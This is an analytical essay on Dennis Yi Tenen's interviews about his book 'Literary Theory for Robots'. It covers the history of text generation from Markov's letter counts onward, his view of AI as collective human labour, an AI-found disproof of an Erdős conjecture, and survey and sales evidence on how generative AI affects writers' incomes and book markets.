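# Dennis Yi Tenen's 2024 interviews and podcasts on AI and writing

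## The book and the interviews

Dennis Yi Tenen is an associate professor at Columbia University, where he teaches literature, and once worked as a software engineer at Microsoft. His short book *Literary Theory for Robots: How Computers Learned to Write* came out in February 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT's release. He discussed it on podcasts, on the radio and in print between October 2023 and June 2025. He argued that artificial intelligence is less new and less like a mind than people commonly say. He described it as the stored work of many people, delivered through a tool, and said that writers relied on templates and mechanical aids long before computers. He thought the danger came mostly from AI makers whom nobody holds responsible.

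Tenen, who comes from Moldova, reached computing through publishing. He told Publishers Weekly that he started in the early 1990s at a small press in Birmingham, Michigan, which made books for cardiologists. He graduated from college with a degree in comparative literature, and Microsoft hired him to build websites. He worked in the company's Windows group, according to his biography page (Tenen, 2024). He later completed a doctorate in comparative literature at Harvard in 2012, then went to Columbia. In a 2025 interview for the magazine Public Seminar, he told Tsering Dolka Gurung that engineering had left him with the habit of asking "How is it made?" about a book, as he would about a toaster he was taking apart.

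His books began with him wondering how the software he was using worked. In a March 2024 interview, published by the Harvard Gazette as *How I learned to stop worrying and love AI*, he traced his first book, *Plain Text* (2017), to discovering that he did not understand how text worked in Microsoft Word. The new one began when Gmail started to complete his messages, a feature Google introduced in 2018. He gave a similar account to Eve Glasberg (2024) in *Don’t Worry, AI Isn’t Taking Over the World*, an interview for Columbia News, where he mentioned phones as well as email. The project therefore started with autocompletion, some years before chatbots could write an essay, which helps to explain why his stock examples are small tools such as the spell-checker and the dictionary.

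### The history in the book

In the excerpt that TIME published on 8 February 2024, Tenen claims that "machines have been getting smarter in this way for centuries". He looks for the evidence in rhetoric, linguistics and literary theory more than in computer science. According to Jennifer Szalai's New York Times review, *How robots learned to write so well*, the book opens with Ibn Khaldun, the fourteenth-century Arab scholar who described the prophecy wheel, or zairajah, a chart of letters and numbers from which an operator worked out the answer to a question by following fixed rules. Tenen then moves to the seventeenth century and the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher's Mathematical Organ, a box of wooden slats that a user could arrange to compose music, write verse or do sums. The Publishers Weekly review, *Literary Theory for Robots* (2023), recounts the poet Quirinus Kuhlmann's objection that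 the box taught its users to parrot information without knowing anything. The same review covers William Cook's *Plotto* of 1928, a manual of branching story situations with which a pulp writer could chart a plot from start to finish, and Noam Chomsky's partly successful attempts in the 1960s to teach English grammar to a computer. Szalai's outline ends with the mathematician Andrey Markov, who counted letters in Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*.

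Tenen told Gurung that the connection between these methods is "not just an analogy" and that there is a lineage. He said that researchers who wanted computers to generate text in the late 1950s and early 1960s began by turning the old paper devices into code. A historian could check that claim program by program. Tenen's account of the older link is less definite. In the printed interview, he first says that zairajah charts themselves produced American pulp fiction in the 1920s, then immediately calls the pulp writers' charts "quite similar" to the medieval circles. Similarity doesn't establish descent, because two people who want to produce many combinations from a few parts may well arrive at a wheel or a chart independently.

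### From letter counts to language models

Markov is the figure in this history closest to present-day AI, and his method is simple enough to work through by hand. Brian Hayes's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (American Scientist, 2013) describes how he came to literature through a dispute about probability. His rival Pavel Nekrasov had drawn a theological conclusion from the law of large numbers, the rule that averages settle as observations increase. Nekrasov thought the law held only for independent events. Because crime statistics obey it, he reasoned that the acts behind them must be independent of one another, and therefore free. Markov proved that dependent events can obey the law too. In January 1913 he presented Pushkin's poem to the Academy of Sciences in St. Petersburg as a real example of such dependence.

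He took the first 20,000 letters, dropped the spaces and punctuation, and sorted every letter into vowel or consonant. There were 8,638 vowels, or 43 percent. If each letter were independent of its neighbour, two vowels should stand side by side with probability 0.43 × 0.43, about 0.19, which comes to some 3,731 pairs in the sample. Markov found 1,104. Vowels and consonants tend to alternate, as anyone who has tried to pronounce a word would expect, and the counts show how strongly. Dividing the 1,104 vowel pairs by the 8,638 vowels gives the chance that another vowel follows a vowel. Scientific American sets out the full set of percentages:

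| Current letter | Next letter is a vowel | Next letter is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Consonant | 66.3% | 33.7% |

This small table is a predictor, and random numbers can turn it into a generator. If the current letter is a vowel, the generator draws a number from 1 to 1,000 and writes another vowel if the number is 128 or lower, or a consonant if it is higher. It then draws again, using the row for the letter just written. Starting from a vowel, the chance that the next three letters are consonant, vowel, consonant is 0.872 × 0.663 × 0.872, or about 50 percent. The chance of three more vowels is 0.128 × 0.128 × 0.128, or about 0.2 percent. A generator that used only the overall share of vowels would produce consonant, vowel, consonant 14 percent of the time.

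Looking further back improves the guess. Markov also counted triples of letters, and Angelo Maria Sabatini (2026), in *Markov reads Puškin, again*, repeated the work by computer on a modern-spelling text and got nearly the same results. One of Markov's coefficients, −0.309, measures how much the chance of another consonant changes when the two previous letters, not just the last one, were consonants. He expressed this change as a fraction of the 66.3 percent chance that a vowel follows a consonant. The chance of another consonant therefore falls from 33.7 percent after one consonant to 0.337 − 0.309 × 0.663, or about 13 percent, after two.

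Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took the step from analysing text to producing it in the middle of the twentieth century. He built strings of pseudo-English by choosing each item according to what had come before, and the strings looked more like English each time he lengthened the context. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) gives a rule for this effect, which is that more likely phrases are more likely to appear meaningful. Hayes wrote a similar program in 1983. It looked up the last few letters in a table, picked the next letter at random according to the listed probabilities, dropped the oldest letter from the context and repeated. The table soon becomes too large, because with 26 letters a context of three needs 17,576 rows and a context of ten needs about 141 trillion, nearly all of them for strings that nobody has ever typed.

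A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, gets round this by calculating the probabilities instead of looking them up. It is trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually a word or a piece of a word. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. The finished model can then calculate probabilities for what follows a passage that was not in its training text. Given "Thanks for your", it might calculate 40 percent for "help" and 25 percent for "time" (the figures are invented), choose one, add it to the passage and calculate again. Gmail uses this process to complete sentences, and chatbots use it to write essays.

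In a passage of his book that brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2024) quotes, Tenen writes that "learning" in a neural network means statistical analysis of datasets too large for a person to comprehend, with none of the play or sense of accomplishment of human learning. He compared text models to weather forecasting models in the Harvard Gazette. On whether a forecasting model can "understand" the weather, he said, "I guess, kind of, maybe, metaphorically?" Text models, he said, are likewise "complicated mathematical realities with great predictive power".

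Markov's table helps explain the loop in which a program predicts, picks and repeats, but not how a modern model arrives at its probabilities. Markov's percentages are counts, and a reader can see where each one came from. A model's probabilities come from a long calculation that even its makers only partly understand. Companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of answers and on tasks with checkable results, so a chatbot's reply is no longer simply the most likely continuation of the text it was trained on.

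Szalai's description of Markov's analysis as a fundamental building block of generative AI is fair for the mathematics, but few people outside Russia had read the Pushkin paper itself. A 1955 English translation circulated only in mimeograph, and the first widely available one appeared in 2006. Hayes had written his text generator before a Russian editor told him that Markov had worked on a poem. Sabatini finds that the paper started no lasting tradition in the study of literature. The idea spread as mathematics, and some of the people who later applied it to language had to rediscover its literary use.

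### The appearances and their records

Tenen began discussing the book publicly four months before it appeared, when he was a guest on the media critic Douglas Rushkoff's podcast, in Team Human's *Dennis Yi Tenen* (2023). Around publication he went on the Groks Science Show and an Indicast podcast, in The Point Blank Show's *Dennis Yi Tenen on his book Literary Theory of Robots* (2024). He also spoke with Krys Boyd on the Texas public broadcaster KERA's programme Think, which later reran the conversation as a "Best of Think". His public talks included an evening for House of SpeakEasy in New York in November 2023, a lecture for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in March 2024, a panel at Columbia's Heyman Center that April and a later talk at Harvard for metaLAB.

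| Date | Outlet and interviewer | Format and length | Record in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Team Human, Douglas Rushkoff | Podcast, 65 or 69 minutes depending on the feed | A listener's automatic transcript, offered for download, with two passages posted online; producers' notes |
| 27 November 2023 | Publishers Weekly | Print, four questions | Printed answers |
| 21 February 2024 | Groks Science Show | Podcast | None; audio only |
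| March 2024 | Harvard Gazette | Print, eight questions | Printed answers, edited for length and clarity |
| 27 March 2024 | The Point Blank Show | Podcast, 51 minutes | Producers' notes |
| 9 April 2024 | Columbia News, Eve Glasberg | Print, six questions | Printed answers |
| 2024 (KERA's page has no date) | KERA's Think, Krys Boyd | Radio and podcast | Producers' note |
| June 2025 | Public Seminar, Tsering Dolka Gurung | Print, nine questions | Printed answers |

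The four printed interviews are the best evidence for what Tenen thinks, though they were edited. When he told the Harvard Gazette that text models have great predictive power, the Gazette added the words "the next letter, word, or sentence" in square brackets to explain what they predict. The explanation is fair, but anyone who quotes Tenen on next-word prediction from this interview is partly quoting his editor.

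Headlines and introductions need more caution than Tenen's own answers. Glasberg's article is headlined "Don't Worry", but his answer was less soothing. When she asked whether the worry about AI taking over the world was excessive, he rephrased the question to ask whether he worried about technology in general taking over, and replied "Not really and all the time". Her introduction attributes to him the view that machine intelligence is no "magical genie" capable of directing its own thought or action. This wording is not from one of his answers, and the announcement of his Smithsonian Associates talk has almost the same sentence, so it probably comes from publicity for the book.

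The Team Human conversation, by contrast, is unpolished speech transcribed by a machine. A listener, posting as kylrth, ran the recording through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, and offered the transcript for download. The listener also posted two passages from it in *Team Human interview with Dennis Yi Tenen* and accepted responsibility for any errors. One passage is about dictionaries, the other about the people who screen violent images for social networks. The listener chose them from more than an hour of talk, so on their own they cannot show what Tenen stressed in the conversation as a whole. They are still useful as a check. Tenen used the dictionary example again with Publishers Weekly the following month, and the image screeners again with the Harvard Gazette in March, so neither example is an accident of transcription or of one editor's taste.

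For the remaining podcasts, only the producers' descriptions exist in writing, and these are even less precise. In the notes to The Point Blank Show, the producers write that Tenen believes AI is "neither Jesus nor a Terminator-like force". The phrase may be his, or it may equally be a producer's embellishment, and the same producers got the title of his book wrong. KERA's note, which compares using AI to relying on a dictionary or a library, is closer to phrasing he used elsewhere, but it is also the station's summary of his spoken argument.

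## AI as the stored work of many people

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that "artificial intelligence is really a thinly veiled collective intelligence," and he told most of his interviewers something similar. He meant it fairly literally. When software corrects a sentence, the people who compiled the dictionaries, wrote the grammars and built the program are helping the writer, often after their deaths.

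On Team Human, in the passages that kylrth transcribed, Tenen used the dictionary as his example. Thousands of people worked for centuries before anyone could easily look up a word, yet nobody who opens a dictionary thinks the book is clever. Tenen conceded that it is "really smart kind of", because it condenses so much earlier work. Most of the contributors are dead, but "they're still present in some ways" whenever somebody writes an essay. He thought people found this hard to picture because the collaboration stretches across so much time and space.

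Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that a writer with enough money could have a team of engineers follow them around, run each sentence through filters, go to the library and check the sources. Software gives everyone else a cheap version of that team. When he spoke to Gurung in 2025, he compared AI to a library. Readers go to a library to "converse with dead authors", and a search box gets them to the right shelf faster. AI speeds this up further, as an interface to the archive it was trained on.

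Lexicographers wrote definitions for strangers to look up, and engineers design software for others to use. But the writers in the archive mostly wrote for their own reasons, with no idea that a company would one day train a model on their books. A language model also often produces sentences that nobody has written before, whereas a dictionary gives its user a definition that somebody wrote.

### Naming who did it

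Tenen thinks that ordinary grammar hides these people. In a passage of the book that Szalai quotes, he writes that "The phone completes my messages" is easier to say than the accurate version, in which an engineering team completes them by writing software based on a dozen research papers. The short sentence misleads because its subject and active verb make it seem complete, so nobody asks who did the work. He gave Publishers Weekly another example, "AI learned how to write a poem", and suggested asking which people, corporations and governments were involved.

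His most serious example was the content filter. Social networks screen out violent and pornographic images, and users credit "the filter". Tenen told Rushkoff that companies often outsource this work to South Asia or to his native Moldova, where people watch the material all day with some help from software. Users see neither the work nor the trauma it causes. In the Harvard Gazette, he credited other scholars with this point. Chatbots rely on similar hidden labour. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) put the number of people employed to rate models' outputs in the tens of thousands.

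Some experimental evidence suggests that the wording matters. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues asked people how they would divide credit and responsibility for a work like the AI-generated portrait that Christie's had sold for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more humanlike divided them differently. Describing the AI as an agent or as a tool changed how humanlike it seemed, which in turn affected who got the credit and responsibility. The experiment supports Tenen's view that phrasing influences judgement, though it can't show which judgement is correct.

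The listener kylrth, who accepted responsibility for errors in the Team Human transcript, jokingly shared it with OpenAI, everyone whose voice is on the web "and the rest of humanity". When blame is spread that widely, no one is held responsible. Responsibility for harm has to rest with the few people who could have prevented it, even if many more share the credit. In the Harvard Gazette, Tenen treated credit and responsibility for harm as separate matters, and used a self-driving car that kills someone as his example of the latter.

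### Whether a model understands

The Harvard Gazette's interviewer also asked about verbs such as "learns" and "understands". Tenen replied with his comparison to weather models, then said of text models, "In some ways perhaps, but mostly no," because understanding is by definition a human concept. His reason doesn't fit his answer. If only humans can understand, by definition, then nothing a model did could count as understanding, yet "in some ways perhaps" implies that understanding comes in degrees and that a model's performance is evidence of it.

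Tenen took a third position in the excerpt that TIME published. He called questions such as whether computers really think "impossible to answer (in the way asked)", because the categories come from human experience, and he preferred to ask how people think with machines. By 2025 he answered the question directly, telling Gurung that templates don't "understand" and that AI doesn't either.

The weather comparison shows that a program can predict very well without anyone feeling the need to say it understands. It is less helpful on what text models can do. Forecasting rain doesn't produce rain, but a model that predicts a sentence has produced a sentence, and one that predicts a proof has produced a proof if every step holds. People also judge weather models by their forecasts, so a sailor who doubts that a model understands storms will still stay in port when it predicts one.

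In his Open Letters Review piece, *Literary Theory for Robots by Dennis Yi Tenen*, Steve Donoghue accused Tenen of using the language he warns against. The book opens with "Computers love to read", and Donoghue objects that computers neither love nor read, that Tenen, a former Microsoft engineer, knows this perfectly well, and that the book therefore "starts with a lie". Tenen also writes, in a passage Szalai quotes, that the machine "thinks, talks, explains, understands, writes, feels, etc., by analogy only", and that readers should be suspicious of every such metaphor.

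By that rule the opening is an analogy. It is also clearly a joke, since the next sentence adds that computers read more than "fiction before going to bed", and "lie" is too strong for a line that would deceive hardly anyone. But Donoghue still has a point, because Tenen objects that "The phone completes my messages" misleads even people who know that phones aren't alive. He therefore can't excuse his own metaphors by saying that readers know better. TIME's readers also weren't given the rule when they read about the loving computers and a "machine child" that went to school.

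### From origin to ability

Tenen never set out his case as a formal argument, but the interviews supply the steps:

1. People built every AI system, and people wrote the text on which its makers trained it.
2. Whatever the system produces comes out of that work.
3. Work that reaches someone through a tool still belongs to the people who did it.
4. The intelligence in the system's output is therefore the combined intelligence of those people.
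5. The system therefore has no intelligence or agency of its own.

The first premise is true of the models he was discussing. The second needs a qualification, because when companies train models on tasks with checkable results, people set the tasks but the models write the attempts themselves.

The last step of Tenen's argument is the weak one. Where a thing came from can settle who deserves credit for it and narrow down who should answer for the harm it does, but it doesn't settle what the thing can do. If a collective origin ruled out intelligence, it would also rule out Tenen's own. "Without tools I don't know anything," he told Gurung, adding that most of his knowledge and creativity is social. In a passage that brettworks quotes, his book draws on the hypothesis of distributed cognition, which holds that people think with their bodies, tools, texts and one another.

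He could answer that people have lived experience and models don't. Szalai reports that the book puts great weight on lived experience because it gives language a core of meaning that syntax can't supply. This may be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on collective labour, since a model that one person wrote from scratch would also lack lived experience.

The book contains a version of the thesis that avoids the bad step. Open Letters Review quotes Tenen as writing that if AI is intelligent, it is "intelligent in the way of a collective", and that it thinks "like a state" and understands "like a corporation". States and corporations consist entirely of people, yet they do things that no member could do alone, including things that no member wanted. In this version, calling AI collective does not imply a limit on its abilities.

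Farrell and colleagues worked out a similar view in more detail. They argue that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers. They compare models with markets as well as with libraries. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which people can act on without knowing the details. Models likewise reorganise what people have written, and Farrell and colleagues suggest that models might find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

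In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi add that a researcher with access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to particular authors. This offers a way to partly check the claim that AI stores the work of many people, which Tenen's dictionary comparison doesn't. But finding the sources behind an answer doesn't show that the answer was already in them.

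### A result no library held

In the 2025 interview, Tenen told Gurung that when AI summarises a topic, "it's giving you the scientific consensus", which is the product of long human collaboration. But a chatbot can also make things up, a fault that Farrell and colleagues call endemic, and in May 2026 an AI model went beyond the scientific consensus.

The case concerns Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* illustrates the mathematician's question with nine dots. In a line they make eight such pairs, and in a three-by-three grid, twelve. A large square grid of n points makes about 2n pairs, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

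Erdős improved on this by using a longer distance. In a grid with spacing 1, a point well inside the grid has 16 partners at distance √65, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and each sum gives eight directions in which to step. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 as the grid grows, Erdős reached roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount as n grows.

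On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new construction replaces these numbers with the integers of larger and larger number systems, which have more symmetries and so yield many more differences of length one, and then maps the result back to the plane. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew that suitable systems exist, but they were surprised that these systems had anything to do with distances between points.

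Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* and added their individual comments. Noga Alon writes that mathematicians commonly believed Erdős was right. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. An accurate summary of the consensus in April 2026 would therefore have been that the conjecture was probably true. Gowers adds that nobody intervened between giving the model the problem and getting the solution.

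A second system later reached the central idea of the proof without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum (2026)* describes a program that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration and produced a 22-page draft. However, the program's designers chose the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so they already knew it would be worth the effort.

Tenen's interviews predate the result, but he could readily reply that people built the model and created the mathematics it used. The mathematicians' comments give that reply a good deal of support. Thomas Bloom attributes the success to superhuman patience and "familiarity with a vast array of technical machinery". Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample in the time they spent studying the model's, if they had been given a reason to look for one.

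Wood also complains that the AI's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work. Victor Wang names three mathematicians, Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, whose papers the model probably used, and asks whether they ever imagined that an AI might derive headline results from those papers. Their work is hidden labour much as Tenen describes it, and "collaboration" seems a generous word for this. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author and no human co-authors, although Lijie Chen ran the model and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. "The model disproved the conjecture" leaves out all of these people, just as "the phone completes my messages" leaves out the engineers.

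The reply therefore supports Tenen's point about credit, but not the claim that AI delivers the consensus, because here the consensus was wrong and the model's answer was right. It also doesn't show that a system made from human work can only repeat that work, since the model used existing tools to reach a new result. A human mathematician would have relied on the same existing theorems, and Gowers writes that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Arul Shankar concludes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Tenen could accept all this and still answer "mostly no" on understanding, since a correct proof doesn't show whether anything understood it.

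Tenen's wording had become more careful shortly before the result. In an interview published by February 2026 in Imminent, a publication of the translation company Translated, he again called AI an interface to shared knowledge. He said it shortens "the distance between individual ignorance and collective expertise", and that scientific discovery happens at the edge of what people collectively don't know. This explains how a student with a chatbot might reach that edge sooner, but not how a model got past it three months later.

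## Whether chatbots threaten writers

In November 2023 Publishers Weekly asked Tenen how much of a threat chatbots posed to professional writers. "I don't see them as a threat," he replied. People have always written with the help of technology, he said, and since the fifteenth century they have worried about what smart tools would do to the intellect. These reasons concern writing in general rather than writing for a living. Across the interviews he predicts that people will keep writing, that professionals will keep earning and that readers will keep wanting human work. He tends to treat evidence for one of these predictions as support for all three, although more people than ever could be writing while fewer of them make a living from it.

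### Templates and the lone genius

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that templates are "the shameful little secret of authorship". Writers have long relied on them, he said, but people still romanticise the author as a solitary genius who invents everything. His favourite examples are commercial, such as *Save the Cat*, a screenwriting manual full of templates for a hit film. He told Gurung that the Perry Mason detective series began as sixty or seventy novels, which their author wrote "through algorithms", meaning plot templates. The New Republic's *AI and the End of the Human Writer*, a review of his book, mentions older cases, including Georges Polti's 1895 list of thirty-six dramatic situations and a self-gumming scrapbook that Mark Twain invented for authors' cuttings.

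This history undermines the romantic picture, but it is less reassuring about jobs. A plot formula leaves most of the work to the writer. Perry Mason's creator, Erle Stanley Gardner, still had to come up with the sentences, and publishers paid him for finished novels. A chatbot can supply both the plot and the sentences. If popular fiction is as formulaic as Tenen says, its authors have more to fear from chatbots than most writers. People in British publishing seem to agree. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes Clementine Collett's survey of 332 of them, including 258 published novelists, between February and May 2025. Two-thirds rated romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60 percent said the same of thriller and crime writers.

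A reader who commented under the Public Seminar interview granted that a collage has its own charm, but objected that people call it a collage and know that it isn't a painting or a charcoal drawing. The reader also doubted that all future writing would be collage, but Tenen had said only that creativity involves reuse. The reader's point about names is harder to answer, because people can recognize a collage by looking at it but often can't tell that a program wrote a novel.

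The New Republic's reviewer objected that the art of the novel lies in how a writer filters borrowed material through her own consciousness, but wondered whether this was special pleading. Tenen is closer to this view than his talk of algorithms suggests. The review quotes him as saying truly human writing needs a wider sense of the world, which an AI can't gain "if words are all it has to go by".

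His advice about students follows from his view of templates. He told Publishers Weekly that ChatGPT can make people lazier, and that teachers need to show students how to use it in ways that improve their thinking and research. He said that if someone copied a piece of *Save the Cat* and submitted it, the work wouldn't be very good, because a writer has to "transcend the tool". He expected people to do this with ChatGPT once they were fluent in it.

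John Warner (2026), in *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, shares Tenen's low opinion of filled-in templates but rejects the remedy. Warner taught writing for years and used to call the five-paragraph essays that schools drilled into his students "writing-related simulations". He thinks chatbots produce the same thing. He also quotes Ethan Mollick, who is much friendlier to AI and calls it a fantastic tool for "good writers". That qualification is awkward for Tenen, because people mostly learn to transcend a tool through practice, and chatbots let them skip the practice. A student who borrows a plot outline still gets some practice from writing the screenplay, whereas a student who asks a chatbot for an essay has nothing left to write.

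### The blacksmith and the village reader

Tenen also wants people to see authorship as labour. He told the Harvard Gazette that blacksmiths in Victorian England felt automation long before authors did, and he mentioned the Hollywood writers' strikes as a sign that it had now reached authors. In his book, as quoted by The New Republic, he writes that people like to pretend mind and language "are exempt from labor history". This is a fair criticism of writers' vanity, but it is little comfort to them, since automation may displace them as it did blacksmiths.

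Asked whether templates make human creativity less valuable, Tenen conceded that automating a kind of work "devalues that particular labor". Two hundred years ago, he said, the only literate person in a small town could charge the neighbours for reading aloud. Mass literacy ended that advantage, and collective intelligence improved. He thought templated emails had likewise improved ordinary people's writing. Human talent "always rises above the average", he added, so if AI sets a new average, the standard keeps rising.

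In his example, the townspeople gained from literacy, but the person who had read to them for money lost a trade. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a better letter to the landlord gains as the townspeople did, while a professional copywriter is in the paid reader's position. Some writers will always be above average, wherever the average lies, but people may not pay them for the difference.

Szalai made a similar objection in her review. Tenen's book suggests that automation frees "today's scribes and scholars" for more creative tasks. She accepted this, but the prospect still seemed bad to her because "an ever-shrinking sliver of the populace" would do the challenging work while a once-flourishing ecosystem collapsed. The New Republic adds that the economy offers little support even to the creative writers it already has.

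Both reviewers are asking how many people will get to do the better work, which Tenen doesn't estimate. The tedious work also pays for much of the creative work. Collett, who ran the Cambridge survey, says that most authors can't live on their novels, so they depend on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which she says are "rapidly drying up". Losing those jobs gives a novelist more time for creative work but less money to live on.

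### How much people still write

Tenen's best-supported prediction is that people will keep writing. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that the marketing firm Graphite analysed 65,000 web addresses and found that new AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human ones, but that the two were roughly equal by October 2025. The news site Semafor later checked a month of guest columns in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, according to beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026). Of 310 columns, AI-detection software labelled 10 as at least 80 percent AI and another 40 as partly AI.

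Book data offer a check on his claim about a rising average. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly e-book releases on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. They measured a book's quality by its number of reader ratings, adjusted for its age, which is closer to a measure of popularity. By this measure, the average book got worse. Most of the gap between AI and human books was due to who published them, because authors who first appeared after ChatGPT produced mostly low-quality work.

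Yet some readers may still be better off. If 2,000 books come out in a month instead of 1,000, and the general standard stays the same, the 100th best book is better than before because it is now in the top 5 percent rather than the top 10. If the extra books are worse on average, this gain shrinks and may vanish. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that on Amazon, books outside the top 100 in each category and month were better than books of the same rank had been before, while the top 100 showed no reliable change. In the revised version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised the benefit readers get from the market by 7 percent in 2025. An earlier draft had projected a long-run gain of between a quarter and a half. AI has therefore given readers more decent books, but it has lowered average quality, which Tenen expected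 to rise.

He also expects the work of writing to change. "Writing tomorrow will look more like directing a film," he told Gurung. He expects the author to generate something, pass it through one filter and then another, and tune the result, much as a director tells a camera crew where to stand. He thinks this will make the profession more interesting.

Some people already work this way. Jennifer Lepp, who published a paranormal mystery every nine weeks, began using the AI writing program Sudowrite as an assistant and gradually let it do more. The New Republic, drawing on a book by the linguist Naomi Baron, reports that she stopped dreaming about her characters and said of the writing, "It didn't feel like mine anymore." ProCopywriters' *Copywriter Survey 2026*, with 573 respondents, found that 74 percent used generative AI at work and that a client, colleague or employer obliged 35 percent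 to use it. Asked about a hypothetical button that would erase generative AI, 64 percent said they would press it, up from 45 percent a year earlier. The survey included no question about their reasons, and some may have been thinking more of the environment than of their own work. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a profession that finds its work more interesting. Unlike a film director, who has a paid crew, a writer who directs software may also be doing without the researcher, the translator and the copy-editor.

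### What writers earn

Tenen's main example of a profession surviving new technology is photography. When phones got good cameras, he told Gurung, people thought professional photographers were finished. "Photographers do very well today, just like before," he said, although they may now have to fly drones and master sophisticated editing tools.

A phone camera is a poor comparison for generative AI because somebody still has to go to the wedding and take the pictures. An image generator can make a picture for a company's brochure without a photographer, though it can't provide a couple with pictures of their own wedding. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports a survey of about 600 members of Britain's Association of Photographers, a fifth of the membership. The survey also found a 65 percent drop in the number of commissioned images that members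 licensed. But respondents' incomes rose by 10 percent over the year, so the evidence is mixed even for photographers. Many writers' work is more like brochure photography than wedding photography, since their clients want a usable text and don't need the writer to have witnessed anything.

Writers already earned little from their work. Publishers Weekly's *Author incomes post small gains* (2023) reports a survey of 5,699 American authors whose median income from all their writing was $5,000 in 2022, before chatbots could have had much effect. In the University of Cambridge survey, 39 percent of novelists said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to in future. Among British copywriters, ProCopywriters found a median income of £33,000 for freelancers and £48,000 for employees, and only 5 percent of employees were considering going freelance. It also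 found that many of freelancing's problems are older than AI. The Australian Society of Authors found a slight improvement in its 2025 survey, with 76 percent of respondents earning under $15,000 from their creative practice, down from 81 percent. All these surveys depend on who chose to answer, and writers who have lost work to AI may be more likely to respond.

Sales records avoid that problem. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels that came out between January 2023 and March 2026. They obtained daily Amazon sales from a major publisher and ran the full text of every book through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram found no AI writing in 63 percent of the books and flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20 percent. The share of sales going to these heavily AI-written books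 rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

The number of released books in the sample grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew about ninefold. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the sample contains no books from before 2023, and thirteen quarters of releases at a constant rate would have made the catalogue grow thirteenfold. A fairer test compares what each book earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books with no detected AI text, 2025 releases earned less on average than 2023 releases in seven of the eight genres. Average revenue per book rose by 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

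This is what one would expect if AI books were crowding out human ones, and it counts against the idea that poor AI books go unnoticed and affect no one else. It isn't proof, because genres differ in many other ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models arrived. Both findings can be true, because established authors have been publishing more, and an author can stay in business by selling more titles that each earn less. Settling the matter would require knowing what such an author now earns in a year, which neither finding shows.

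### What readers prefer

Tenen argues that readers don't want literature from machines, however good the machines become. When Gurung asked whether AI would change how people value literature, Tenen asked whether anyone would want to watch robots play football at supersonic speed. He said that people want to watch humans "trying, failing, shouting at each other", and that literature is a human game too.

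Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested which passages readers choose when they don't know whether a human or an AI wrote them. They had 28 writers who had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) at leading American creative-writing programmes write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content.

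The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, training it further on each author's complete works. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe each one, and trained GPT-4o to turn the description back into the excerpt. They left out the passages they would test it on. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups judged which passage was better written and, in separate comparisons, which was closer to the author's style.

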